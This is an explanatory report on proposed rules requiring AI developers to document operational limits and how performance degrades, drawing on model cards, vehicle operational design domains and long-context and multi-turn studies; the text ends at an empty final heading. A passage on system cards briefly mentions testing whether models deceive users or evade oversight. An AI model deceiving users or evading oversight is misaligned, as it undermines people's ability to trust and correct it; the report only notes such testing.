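# Rules requiring AI developers to document performance limits and how performance degrades

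## What a duty to document operational limits would ask for

A legal duty to document operational limits would require AI developers, the companies that build AI models or systems and place them on the market, to state the conditions under which their product works, how well it works under them, and how its performance falls outside those conditions. Makers of electronic components routinely publish similar information. A datasheet gives a part's performance under different test conditions, so an engineer who needs the part to work in the cold can look up whether it will.

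Operational limits are harder to document for an AI system than for a circuit board. A conventional program follows rules that somebody wrote, but most current AI systems rest on a neural network whose behaviour comes from training on very large amounts of data, and nobody can find its limits by reading the code. Nguyen (2026) observes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers can predict how such networks behave only in settings close to those they have already studied. Ability is also "jagged", in that a model may solve research-level mathematics and then get trivial arithmetic wrong. Success at a hard task is therefore poor evidence of success at an easier one, and a developer has to find the limits by testing.

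### Why one score is not enough

Developers usually report ability as a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. Suppose an online shop wants to use an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by operating other software, to cancel orders and issue refunds. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the document that accompanies the model of that name, reports a score of 90.8% on the retail part of τ2-bench, a simulation of customer service. From this score, the shop can guess that the agent would handle about nine in ten similar requests, but not which ones.

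That affects how the shop would use the agent. If the failures cluster, say on orders split between two cards, staff can take over those orders and leave the rest to the agent, but if the same number of failures falls at random, somebody has to check everything. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that accuracy alone does not distinguish between these two agents, or between a harmless formatting error and a deleted file. The researchers ran 15 models repeatedly on two benchmarks, one of them the predecessor of the shop's test. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. Some models also coped much worse than others when a request was reworded, so an agent might handle "cancel my subscription" but fail on "end my plan". Wrong charges and refunds were the most common breach of the rules in the customer-service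 test. The researchers kept only 26 of that test's 50 airline tasks, because the other 24 contained errors, so the general pattern is more solid than any ranking of the models.

The shop also differs from the simulation. *AI Exposure and AI Resilience* (2026), a framework for assessing software businesses, warns that standardised results do not automatically carry over to a company's own processes, partly because a model may miss company-specific rules and exceptions. The shop would have the same problem even if the model scored 95%.

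### The four parts of a record

A fuller record would cover the conditions of valid use, performance within those conditions, behaviour outside them, and change over time. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) presents an IBM Research questionnaire for suppliers of AI services that covers all four. It also gives sample answers on each part for an invented company whose service checks fingerprints for door locks.

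The conditions of valid use are precise. The service accepts images at 500 dots per inch from optical sensors, and the supplier discloses that it has tested the service only on call-centre employees. Automated-vehicle engineers call such a specification an operational design domain and define it by road class, weather and speed. *Embodied AI in Action* (2026), a report from a congress of automotive engineers, recommends settling these boundaries early, on the grounds that a well-bounded system is generally easier to validate.

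For performance within the conditions, the supplier reports an equal error rate of 3.7% on a public set of test prints. At the setting where the two error rates are equal, the service wrongly admits strangers in 3.7% of their attempts and wrongly rejects the right person in 3.7% of theirs. A lock maker who wants no wrong admissions on that test must accept 12.4% wrong rejections. So even within the conditions, the buyer needs more than one error rate, along with the setting each applies to.

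The sheet is vaguer about other conditions. It lists "extremely poor" performance on images from other types of sensor and "degradation" for people with frequent cuts on their hands, with no figure for either. It omits the performance boundary, which is the point at which measured performance falls below a stated minimum as a condition changes. It also omits the degradation behaviour, which is how performance changes towards and past that point: gradually or abruptly, with or without warning. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) puts this to buyers as the question of whether the system degrades smoothly or collapses. A lock maker reading the sheet could only guess that performance collapses with a different sensor and declines gradually with cuts. The duty would also cover the quality of the evidence. Among the limitations a developer might record, *Industrial AI Robustness Card*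 (2025) lists reliance on simulated extreme cases that have not yet occurred in practice.

The sheet has almost no information about change over time. Performance can drift after release because the world, the users or the model has changed. The supplier answers "Proprietary" when asked how it monitors the service for drift, which the questionnaire permits. Yet the algorithm dates from 2010 and the cloud service from 2017, and the supplier plans to retrain the next version on its customers' fingerprints, after which every figure on the sheet would have to be measured again. Arnold and colleagues want a new sheet whenever the service changes. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which compares AI governance with aviation certification, goes further and proposes a kind of expiry date. The document would list the events that make it out of date, such as a large update to the files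 a system searches, along with a time limit and the person responsible for starting a re-test.

The invented sheet shows that a company can answer every question on a form and still not tell the buyer half of what matters, though it isn't evidence of what real suppliers do.

### Disclosure and minimum standards

A duty to document would not stop the fingerprint company from selling its service. The company could comply in full by disclosing the 12.4%, and the lock maker would decide whether to buy. A minimum standard, by contrast, sets a level of performance and keeps products below it off the market or out of certain uses. Arnold and colleagues describe an arrangement in finance that is comparable to a duty to document. The US Securities and Exchange Commission requires a company that issues stock to disclose its finances and risks. It examines the documents and expects corrections, but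 nobody independently rates the stock.

One reason to keep the two apart is that the right minimum depends on the use. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. It may be a useful assistant if a person reviews its output, but unacceptable if it runs unattended. They suggest that organisations set their own thresholds before moving an agent from a trial to real work.

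A performance boundary is the point where performance drops below a stated minimum, so a developer has to choose that minimum before drawing the boundary. A documentation duty would require the developer to disclose that choice, but it would not settle how high the minimum should be. A developer who picks a low one gets a wider boundary, which makes the system look better.

### The model and the system

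A model is the trained component, and a system is the product somebody builds on it by adding instructions, tools, filters and an interface. The same model can perform very differently depending on the system around it. Google DeepMind reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored 64.7% on a test of command-line work in one harness (the program that passes the model its tasks and runs its commands) and 77.3% in another.

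Safeguards can also make the product customers use differ from the model that was tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers two products, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, that have the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Fable is open to general users and blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, some of which Mythos will carry out for vetted customers. The company notes in each part of the card which of the two it tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how the model handled difficult requests without its system-level safeguards. That is a sensible way to test the model itself, but customers only use it with those safeguards in place.

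A limit that is accurate for the model may therefore be too strict or too lenient for the system. Arnold and colleagues observed that safe components can form an unsafe system, and that engineers can sometimes build a safe system from unsafe components. *TechOps* (2025), a set of documentation templates for the EU AI Act, accordingly has a separate template for the finished application. The difference between the model's limits and the system's is greatest for general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and go into many products. Their developers can test the models, but they cannot test systems that other companies have not yet thought of.

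### Who writes, reads and checks

The online shop probably would not build its own agent. It might buy one from a software company that pays for access to Google's model. Google is the model's developer, or "provider" in EU law. The software company is a downstream provider, a firm that builds its own system on someone else's general-purpose model. The shop is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work. Each company in this chain knows something different about the agent's limits. Google has the model's test results, the software company knows what tools and instructions it added, and only the shop knows what its customers write. A complete record for the agent would have to combine the information from Google and the software company, and let the shop compare it with its customers' messages. Arnold and colleagues expected buyers further down a chain to press their suppliers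 for this information, much as retailers do.

Different readers need different things from the documentation. A deployer needs to match the stated conditions to its own workplace. For high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, the EU AI Act already requires instructions for deployers, and *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns that requirement into a list of questions for developers. One question is how the deployer will learn that a CV comes from someone outside the groups the developer tested the system on. A downstream provider needs test conditions described in enough detail to repeat them, and a regulator needs claims specific enough to be proved false. Members of the public, including people a system has turned down for a job or a loan, may want grounds for a complaint.

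The simplest form of checking is for the developer to test its own product and vouch for the result. Arnold and colleagues started from this arrangement, which other industries call a supplier's declaration of conformity. They recognised that a supplier free to choose its metrics and test conditions may choose ones that suit it, so they proposed standardising the tests precisely enough for customers to repeat them. They expected outside bodies to certify products only where the stakes are highest, as with children's products in the United States, which an accepted laboratory has to test. An auditor here means someone independent of the developer who compares the record with the system. At present, developers do most of the testing. Anthropic, for example, ran most of its evaluations in-house and brought in external evaluators for some of the gravest risks.

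### From model cards to system cards

The best-known precedent for such a record is the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with a one- or two-page record of its intended uses, test data and results, broken down by groups of people and by conditions such as the environment or recording equipment. The proposal was a response to cases like commercial face recognition, where errors that fell most heavily on darker-skinned women were discovered only after the products were in use. The card also includes a section on out-of-scope uses, inspired by warning labels on food and toys. One sample entry is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens", where a token is a word or a fragment of one. This entry states a performance limit but gives no figure for how the model performs beyond it, for example at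 90 tokens.

The name came into common use, and the large laboratories now publish a document of this kind for most major releases, though sometimes late. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google promised to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. Eleven months later, Fortune (2025) reported that the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was missing, and a spokesperson said it was forthcoming. It has since appeared in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an online list with dozens of entries.

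The contents now differ greatly from those in the two-page proposal. Anthropic and OpenAI call their documents system cards, and Anthropic's has more than 200 pages, about 40 of which report capabilities. Most of the rest covers dangerous uses, such as weapons and hacking, and the model's conduct, including whether it deceives its users or evades oversight. These matters are serious, but they are not what the shop wanted to know. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards and found that technical categories of information appeared in over 90% of them, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than 50%.

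Where model cards do cover ordinary limits, the detail varies considerably. Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro shows performance falling on longer inputs. On a test of finding particular items in a long text, the model scored 84.9% at 128,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, and 26.3% at a million tokens, the longest input it accepts. The first figure is an average and the second a reading at a single length, so they are not strictly comparable, and the card has no scores in between to show where the drop begins. Still, a buyer can see that the model may accept an input without handling it well. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), published six months later for another model with the same maximum input, gives only the score at 128,000 tokens, which is 97.0%. Its paragraph on known limitations mentions hallucinations, occasional slowness and the model's knowledge cutoff date,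 and refers readers to an earlier card for more.

OpenAI warns that the error rates on its hardest safety tests do not represent ordinary traffic. It later added that finding no failures in its alignment tests, which check whether the model stays within its instructions and authority, does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. These warnings are fair, but they leave deployers to work out the model's limits themselves.

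Whether the law should require more depends on three questions. The first is whether a developer could define a model's limits and measure its performance beyond them, even when nobody fixed the model's uses in advance. The second is how much of the duty already exists in the EU AI Act, American law and technical frameworks, medical device regulation, or rules requiring developers to disclose where their training data came from. The third is whether an auditor can check the documents, since the developer usually holds the model, the test data and the records of use.

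## How the boundary of valid use is defined

Engineers of automated vehicles define an operational design domain (ODD) in five steps. They choose the relevant conditions, set a range for each, test the system within those ranges, find a way to detect when conditions fall outside them, and decide what the system should do when that happens. Other industries have begun to copy the method, and a factory camera is a simple example of how it works.

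### Inspecting welds

In *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026) at the train manufacturer Alstom discuss a model that looks for defects in photographs of welds. The example comes from Confiance.AI, a French research programme. Experts on the welding process chose limits for the part's angle, its position and the brightness of the photographs. The part may be turned up to 30 degrees from its normal angle in either direction and may lie up to 5 millimetres from its expected place. The paper gives no figures for brightness, so a factory would have to ask for that limit before checking it.

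A part can meet every limit and still be hard to inspect. One that lies at 28 degrees, 4 millimetres out of place and in poor light is inside the ODD, but the training data may have included nothing like it. Tests therefore have to cover combinations of conditions, especially near the limits. If the model does badly there, *Defining the operating environment*, a safety assurance guide from the University of York, recommends restricting the conditions further. The factory might, for example, lower the maximum angle to 20 degrees.

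In this case, software can fairly easily detect when a photograph falls outside the boundary of valid use, because it can calculate brightness from the pixels and estimate the angle from the part's outline. When a photograph fails a check, the factory can set it aside and send the part to a human inspector. This causes little disruption because the inspection isn't urgent.

Conditions that the experts left off the list are harder to catch. A new alloy or a greasy lens could change every photograph while brightness, angle and position all stay within range. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues compare leaving an ODD to data drift, in which incoming data differ significantly from the training data. Statistical tests can detect such a change even when its cause isn't on the list. The researchers consider detection feasible and worry more about retraining the model afterwards, because that may require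 revising the ODD, which is slow and expensive.

The 30-degree limit is also a design decision, and it may not match the angle at which performance drops. The model might work just as well at 35 degrees, or start missing defects at 27. The factory would have to measure how performance changes with angle to find out.

### Driving, where the boundary has legal force

The usual definition of an ODD comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers. The conditions that make up an ODD can include weather, place, time of day, and features that the road must have or lack. Standardland's *ODD*, an entry in a vocabulary of standards, gives the example of a vehicle that operates only in a defined area, in daylight and at no more than 25 miles per hour. All the conditions must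 hold at once, so this vehicle is outside its ODD after sunset, even on a street within the defined area.

When an automated vehicle leaves the conditions it was designed for, what happens next depends on its level of automation. At Level 3, a person has to take over when the system signals them to. At Level 4, the system itself has to reach what SAE International calls a minimal risk condition, for instance by pulling onto the hard shoulder and switching on the hazard lights.

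SAE's document imposes no requirements. The manufacturer decides where the ODD ends, and SAE acknowledges that the manufacturer may have both technical and business reasons, such as expected revenue. A company could keep its cars out of a suburb because few people there would pay for a ride. Without test results, an ODD is therefore weak evidence of what a system can or cannot do.

Companies also need a common way to write ODDs. According to ASAM's *OpenODD Concept Paper*, the British specification PAS 1883 supplies a list of attributes, and the international standard ISO 34503 uses that list in a high-level format for defining ODDs. With a shared format, a city could compare two operators' ODDs line by line. AVSC, an industry consortium, has published a framework and word list for explaining ODDs to public agencies and the public.

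EU law makes the ODD binding for fully automated vehicles. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the manufacturer still sets the boundaries, but the vehicle has to recognise them. The regulation lists seven conditions:

- rain and snow
- time of day
- light intensity
- fog and mist
- road and lane markings
- road category
- geographical area, where applicable

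The vehicle must anticipate when it will leave its operating limits, as well as detect when it has left them. At the boundary, it must bring itself to a safe stop and warn any operator. The manufacturer must also write an operating manual that states restrictions such as a speed limit or "no snow". The manual is submitted to the approval authority with the application, becomes an annex to the approval certificate, and must be available to the vehicle's owner. Approval in this field therefore already requires something close to documentation of operational limits.

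These boundary rules call for the car to stop and don't cover how well it would have driven on through the snow. That omission is reasonable for a vehicle that can stop, but it would be a serious gap for a product that keeps operating outside its limits, as most text models do.

An amendment for automated parking shows how much detail a working boundary needs. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), a car that wrongly appears to have left its operational design domain (ODD), perhaps because of a brief positioning error, may continue once it confirms that it is still inside. The operating manual must include a process for assessing planned changes to the ODD, and the approval authority sets the criteria for passing the tests.

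Similar rules may soon apply more widely. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reported in June that a United Nations forum had approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The United Nations (2026) sent a draft regulation to governments on 30 July. It will be adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object within six months, so it is not yet in force as of December 2026.

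### Aviation and rail

*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the German Aerospace Center, explains that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency uses a definition of the operational design domain (ODD) close to the automotive one and applies it to any AI-based system. The paper divides an ODD into two parts. The "taxonomy" lists the conditions and their ranges, such as an aircraft's altitude. The "ontology" describes how the conditions depend on one another, such as how an aircraft's landing speed depends on the weather and visibility. Without the ontology, an ODD would accept any permitted speed in any permitted weather, including combinations that no pilot would attempt.

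Railways have their own specification, DIN DKE SPEC 99004, published in 2025. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues note that the industry still uses AI only where safety does not depend on it. The highest safety level in rail, which covers functions such as the interlocking that keeps trains off conflicting routes, requires fewer than one hazardous failure in 100 million hours. AI developers typically aim for 80–99% accuracy. The first figure is measured per hour and the second per prediction, but no conversion would bring them close. A narrower ODD can remove some of the hard cases, though the researchers warn that even high-performing models remain vulnerable to data unlike their training data.

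### Boundaries drawn from data

Experts can usually state the range of a single condition, but it is much harder to write down how conditions depend on each other, particularly when weather is involved. Christensen and colleagues propose deriving the boundary from records of past operation instead.

Each record is a point described by several numbers, such as altitude and speed. The method surrounds each point with a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. The bells are wider where the records lie close together and narrower around isolated ones. For a new situation x, the method combines its closeness to all N records into one score:

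α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

Suppose a new situation scores 0.5 against one record, 0.6 against another and close to 0 against the rest. Its combined score is 1 − (0.5 × 0.4), or 0.8. If that reaches the threshold, the situation counts as inside the ODD.

The researchers hold back some of the records and decide what share of valid situations they would accept wrongly excluding, say 10%. They then set the threshold so that it excludes no more than that share of the held-back records. If they also have examples known to be outside the ODD, the method shrinks the most influential bells until all those examples score below a fixed cap.

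The researchers tested this on two components of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose ODD they already knew. For the vertical component, they used 622,110 recorded states and a million test points. More than 99% of the points the method accepted were inside the known ODD. But at the chosen threshold, it accepted only 59% of the test points that belonged inside, and 46% for the horizontal component, because the records did not cover large parts of the ODD. The method errs towards exclusion, which is safer in a cockpit. A simpler technique, which draws the tightest convex outline around the data, was much worse at excluding gaps in the data. It wrongly accepted 55% of points from a region the researchers had deliberately excluded, compared with 4% for the new method and less than 1% once the new method had examples from that region.

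The approach depends on somebody choosing which quantities to record and labelling the records correctly. It also assumes that future operation will resemble the past, and Christensen and colleagues have not tested what happens when it does not. The most important limitation, which they acknowledge, is that the resulting region shows where data are dense rather than where operation is safe. It therefore includes dangerous manoeuvres that appear often in the records and excludes safe ones that nobody has recorded. They recommend using the result as one piece of evidence in a wider safety case.

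### Khlaaf's proposal for general-purpose models

Each system above performs one task. Khlaaf (2023) proposed extending the ODD to models that perform many tasks in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. She wrote the paper for the security company Trail of Bits in March 2023, and it appeared again as a preprint in June 2026.

Khlaaf argues that most assessments of AI examine a system's general properties without asking where it will operate. She says this makes evaluating the risk of a general-purpose model "intractable", because the model has too many applications, each with its own risks. She compares the problem with aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no standard procedure for a "generic" vehicle. She proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

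Each assessment would work through five categories:

- **Application or domain:** the field of use, such as law, finance or health.
- **Users and agents:** everyone involved, including end users, the people about whom the model makes predictions, and the workers who label its training data.
- **Vector:** the part of the system through which harm could arise, such as the training data, the model itself or the interface.
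- **Protected characteristics:** age, race, disability and similar attributes.
- **Assets:** what the organisation could lose or expose, such as data, money or computing power.

One of Khlaaf's examples is a model that classifies skin cancer from images. The hazard is that the training data underrepresent some groups, the trigger is using the model on a patient whose skin is not white, and the possible effect is a missed cancer. The application is health, the vector is training data, and the protected characteristic is race. The assessor gives each hazard a risk index that combines its severity and likelihood. The assessor then proposes mitigations and recalculates the index, repeating both steps until no unacceptable risk remains.

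The index is weakest on likelihood. Khlaaf writes that determining it is "beyond the scope of this paper", because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Her sample form still rates the skin-cancer hazard as critical in severity and "probable", but she gives no method for arriving at "probable". Without such a method, an assessor cannot use the index for its main purpose, which is to decide whether rare but severe hazards should take priority over frequent but minor ones.

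Khlaaf's categories, as they stand, are better suited to finding hazards than to drawing a boundary. A driving ODD can include a rainfall limit because a car can measure rain and stop when there is too much. "Race" has no range to set, so a clinic has no defined point at which to stop using the model. To set a usable limit, the developer would have to report which skin tones it tested and how many cancers the model missed on each. Organisations would need to add finer categories of their own, as Khlaaf invites them to do.

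Her claim about intractability holds for risk, since the harm from a wrong answer depends on what someone does with it. It is less convincing for performance, because a developer can document a good deal about a model before anyone has chosen an application. For example, Google DeepMind could measure how well Gemini 3.1 Pro finds items in a long text without knowing whether the text would be a contract or a novel.

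### What a text model's boundary could contain

The online shop from the earlier example wants an AI agent to handle cancellations and refunds. The software company that sells the agent could limit it to English messages of up to 2,000 tokens about existing orders, and to two tools, one that cancels an order and one that issues a refund.

Some of these limits are precise. A program can count tokens exactly, and the company knows which tools it has connected. Language is a little harder to determine, because customers mix languages and write in dialect, but software can usually identify it. The subject of a message is much less clear. "The vase arrived broken and cut my hand" is a request for a refund and possibly the start of a legal claim, so two careful people could disagree about whether it falls within the limits.

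Other things that affect performance cannot go on the list. Rabanser and colleagues found that the wording of a request matters, but wording has no scale on which to set a limit. Difficulty is no easier to specify, because ability is so uneven across tasks. The agent also cannot check every claim a customer makes about what was in the parcel. A message could satisfy every condition and still lead to a wrong refund, so the list would have to include an error rate for messages that meet its conditions.

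The company could instead try to derive the boundary from data. It could convert past messages into lists of numbers, as language software routinely does, and flag new messages that lie far from the old ones. However, these lists often contain hundreds of numbers per message, and Christensen and colleagues had difficulty with only five. In a test with sparse five-dimensional data and a fixed threshold, the overlap between the derived region and the true one was at most 3% with their default rule for the width of the bells, and up to 59% with another setting. The method's central weakness would also remain, since a common type of message would count as inside the boundary even if the agent regularly got it wrong.

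The company would also have to define what the agent does when a conversation leaves the boundary of valid use. Handing over to a member of staff is usually a good choice, but it can leave a task half finished. Suppose the customer mentions the cut hand after the agent has cancelled the order but before it has issued the refund. If the agent stops there, the customer has neither the vase nor the money. A software agent needs its own version of the minimal risk condition, such as completing the refund or restoring the order before handing over.

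### One boundary per application

Khlaaf's rule that each use needs its own assessment resembles SAE International's approach to cars. SAE gives each driving feature its own operational design domain, even when one vehicle offers cruise control, a traffic-jam feature and automated parking that share much of the same hardware and software. Similarly, one general-purpose model could support a refund agent and a contract reader, each with its own limits.

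Defining a boundary for each application suits the refund agent, because the downstream provider that built it can test it on the actual task. But the provider did not train the model and cannot see what went into it, so it has to define the boundary with only part of the evidence. When Google releases a new version of the model, the old test results may no longer apply, and the provider has to repeat the tests.

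Vehicle regulation deals with a similar split, and the 2026 amendment makes the manufacturer of an automated parking feature solely responsible for compliance, even when others help to deploy or operate it. The manufacturer must also arrange with its suppliers for its safety management to cover their work. A car company has enough buying power to insist on this, but a small software firm that rents a model from Google probably does not. That is an argument for placing part of the duty on the model's developer by law. The developer could report results for conditions that many applications share, including input length, language and tool use, and the downstream provider could select the ones that matter for its product.

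For general chat assistants, the model's developer often sells directly to the public, with no downstream provider, and users decide the application. The nearest equivalent in driving is Level 5, which has no ODD limit but still requires the system to drive wherever a typically skilled person reasonably could. Level 5 also describes design intent, and SAE International says that a feature does not drop to Level 4 merely because it meets a road it cannot handle. A failure likewise doesn't reclassify an assistant with no stated limits, but the assistant also has no standard like Level 5's, so no single failure could show that a user had taken it beyond its proper use. Its developer could at least list the languages, lengths and subjects it has tested, with the results, and state that it has no results for the rest. Users would then know which uses had been tested, though the assistant would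 still respond to requests outside them.

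## How degradation is measured and reported

To base a limit such as the weld camera's 30 degrees on evidence, a developer has to test the system at several values of the condition and find where performance drops below an acceptable level.

### From test results to a boundary

A fictional company sells a contract summariser that accepts up to 200,000 tokens at once, a limit called its context window. The company tests it on contracts and counts the summaries with a material error, such as a missing termination clause. The error rate is 2% for contracts of 10,000 tokens, 4% at 50,000 and 9% at 150,000.

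The error rate is a function of one condition, length, so call it e(c). Suppose the company tolerates errors in at most 5% of summaries. The performance boundary is then the shortest length at which e(c) rises above 5%. It lies somewhere between the second and third tests, and if errors rise in a straight line between them, the company can calculate it:

50,000 + (5 − 4) / (9 − 4) × 100,000 = 70,000 tokens

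The program therefore accepts 200,000 tokens but meets the standard only up to about 70,000. Other reasonable choices would have given a very different figure.

| Choice | Errors at 10,000, 50,000 and 150,000 tokens | Ceiling | Boundary in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 2%, 4%, 9% | 5% | about 70,000 |
| Stricter ceiling | 2%, 4%, 9% | 3% | about 30,000 |
| Looser ceiling | 2%, 4%, 9% | 8% | about 130,000 |
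| Count only wrong sums and dates | 1%, 2%, 4.5% | 5% | above 150,000 |
| Use contracts with more cross-references | 3.5%, 5.5%, 10.5% | 5% | about 40,000 |

A company could report a more impressive boundary by counting fewer kinds of error, without improving the program. The choice of metric can matter just as much in real tests. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), which measures how reliable language models are at their worst, scores each model on several metrics. At low effort, a setting that limits how much a model reasons before answering, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% on the most lenient metric and 74.3% on the strictest. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 99.3% and 35.3%. A buyer who saw only the lenient scores would think the two models were almost equally good.

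An average can also hide the boundary. If 90% of a customer's contracts are 10,000 tokens long and the rest are 150,000, the overall error rate is 2.7%, well under the ceiling, even though the program fails the standard on every long contract.

The straight line is an assumption too. The three results would look the same if errors stayed at 4% up to 140,000 tokens and then jumped, and some measured curves are even less regular. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) tests how well models count items scattered through a text. With 20 items, a Gemma model from Google counted correctly in 0 of 30 attempts at 5,000 tokens, 21 of 30 at 8,000, and 0 of 30 at 15,000. The researchers did not identify the cause. The summariser company should at least test near 70,000 tokens before printing that number, using enough contracts to distinguish a 4% error rate from a 6% one.

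Degradation is gradual when performance declines steadily as the condition changes, and abrupt when it drops sharply over a narrow range. If the decline is gradual, a customer who feeds the summariser 75,000 tokens takes on only slightly more risk than at 70,000. If it is abrupt, the customer needs to stay well short of the boundary.

A failure is silent when the wrong output looks like a right one. A summariser fails silently if it leaves out the termination clause without comment, but openly if it reports that it could not process pages 80 to 120, because the customer can then read those pages. Both gradual and abrupt degradation can be silent, so a record has to describe the warning signs separately from the degradation curve.

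### Longer inputs

Length is a convenient condition to study because researchers can vary it in exact steps. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, tested 26 models at eight lengths from 8,000 to a million tokens, doubling the length each time. To get one score from each curve, they average the results at each pair of neighbouring lengths, weight that average by the distance between them, and divide the total by the whole range. The fictional summariser is right 98%, 96% and 91% of the time, so its score would be:

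(40,000 × 97 + 100,000 × 93.5) / 140,000 = 94.5%

The method is good for ranking models because a model loses points if its accuracy starts high and then collapses. But it cannot replace the curve, because a program that was right 94.5% of the time at every length would get the same score and still exceed the 5% error ceiling, even on the shortest contract.

Huang and colleagues calculated each model's overall score twice, once for lengths up to 128,000 tokens and once for lengths up to a million. The second score was 24.3% lower on average, but the drop ranged from 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 60.5% for a version of GLM-4.7 without reasoning. Part of the decline occurred because the researchers cut out the middle of any text that was too long for a model's context window.

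Losses also varied by task within a single model. When the range extended to a million tokens, GPT-5.2 still scored 98 out of 100 at learning a task from examples, but its score for retrieving particular items fell from 88 to 47. Agentpedia, a website about AI agents, quotes a similar contrast for Claude Mythos 5 on GraphWalks, a test that describes a network as a long list of links. At a million tokens, the model scored 97.5 at finding the points that link directly to a given one and 79.4 at tracing links outwards.

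*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) explains why a search test can overstate performance. The paper tests 30 models on three kinds of task. Recall tasks require finding a fact in the text. State tracking tasks require working out a result after many changes, such as which cup hides a ball after repeated swaps. Pattern learning tasks require predicting something, such as a chess player's next move, from many past examples.

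Recall stayed fairly steady as inputs grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, but some models lost up to 80% of their performance on the other tasks. State tracking declined smoothly. Pattern learning sometimes improved at first, because longer inputs contain more examples, and then declined.

Reading a contract with several amendments requires state tracking, because the price on page 3 may have changed twice by page 90. If the summariser company tested only whether its program could find clauses, it would set the boundary too high. But Yen and colleagues told the models not to write code to solve the state-tracking tasks, so a product that allows code might do better.

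Some studies find a sudden drop, or no clear change, rather than a gradual decline. *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) describes a collapse past a threshold within a 128,000-token window. F1, a score that penalizes both missed and wrongly included items, fell from about 0.55 to 0.3. *GraphNIAH* (2026) found no statistically significant change between 200,000 and 922,000 tokens in either of two models. GPT-5.6 Luna scored consistently low, between 38% and 44%. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% to 60%, a drop that could well be real even though the test was too small to confirm it.

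The study closest to the contract example is *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), which tested how accurately models answer questions about documents. Accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points across 26 models as length increased from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, and only one model did not get worse. Much of the loss came from invented answers. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B made up details about things that were not in the documents 42% of the time at 32,000 tokens and 54% at 128,000. The researchers used each model's best settings at each length, so a company that kept the default settings might see worse results. Llama 3.3 is now an old model, so its error rates should not stand in for those of current products.

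### Long conversations and long tasks

Customers often give an assistant its instructions piece by piece. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Laban and colleagues imitated this by splitting maths problems into parts and revealing one part per message. All 15 models did substantially worse than when they received the whole problem at once, mainly because they guessed at the missing details and answered too early. The 2026 paper found that deleting a model's earlier replies from the conversation recovered some of the lost performance. A software company can therefore change its product's performance limits by changing how the product stores a conversation, even if the model stays the same.

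Later models still have the problem. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) simulated users who change their minds partway through a task, and accuracy fell by up to about 30% compared with the same task given in one message. DeepSeek V3.2 had one of the largest drops, on database queries. GPT-5.1 often used up its 100 permitted tool calls on software tasks. OpenAI and DeepSeek have both released newer models since, so these figures don't describe their current products.

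*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that document search improved the model's answers, but the model still did worse in conversations than on single questions. The search method that did best on single questions had the largest drop in performance in conversation.

*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' questions and found that models declined in different ways. GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on the first question and 59.0 on the second. Claude Haiku started at 72.3 and had lost 25 points by the third. A Llama model got worse with every question. It is hard to tell how much of the decline came from the conversation itself, because a patient's follow-up may be harder than the opening question. The sample also shrank from 238 conversations to 40 by the sixth question, so the later scores come from unusually long conversations. Laban's design avoids these issues by using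 the same maths problem in both conditions.

Models can also break work that was already correct as a conversation continues. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), simulated users asked six models for a program and then for a series of changes over eight messages. Depending on the model, 40–73% of the programs lost something that had worked before, and later messages rarely restored it. A user who checks only the newest feature would not notice the loss.

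A simple formula gives a first estimate of how an agent's success rate falls as tasks require more steps. If the agent completes each step correctly with probability p, and errors are independent, it completes T steps with probability p to the power T. At 98% per step, it would finish 85% of eight-step tasks but only 52% of 32-step tasks. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found geometric declines of this kind across 10,664 runs. According to the paper, testers can infer almost nothing from a good result on short tasks about performance twenty steps later unless they fit the curve.

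The formula can overestimate success. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that average success across ten models fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones. For one of them, Qwen3 30B, the formula predicted 33% success on long tasks, but the model achieved 22%. The researchers suggest that errors are linked because an agent that has formed a wrong idea tends to stick to it. Average success then rose slightly, to 52.1%, on the longest tasks, which the formula would not predict either. A developer needs to test a model on 32-step tasks before stating a limit for them.

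### Unfamiliar languages and questions

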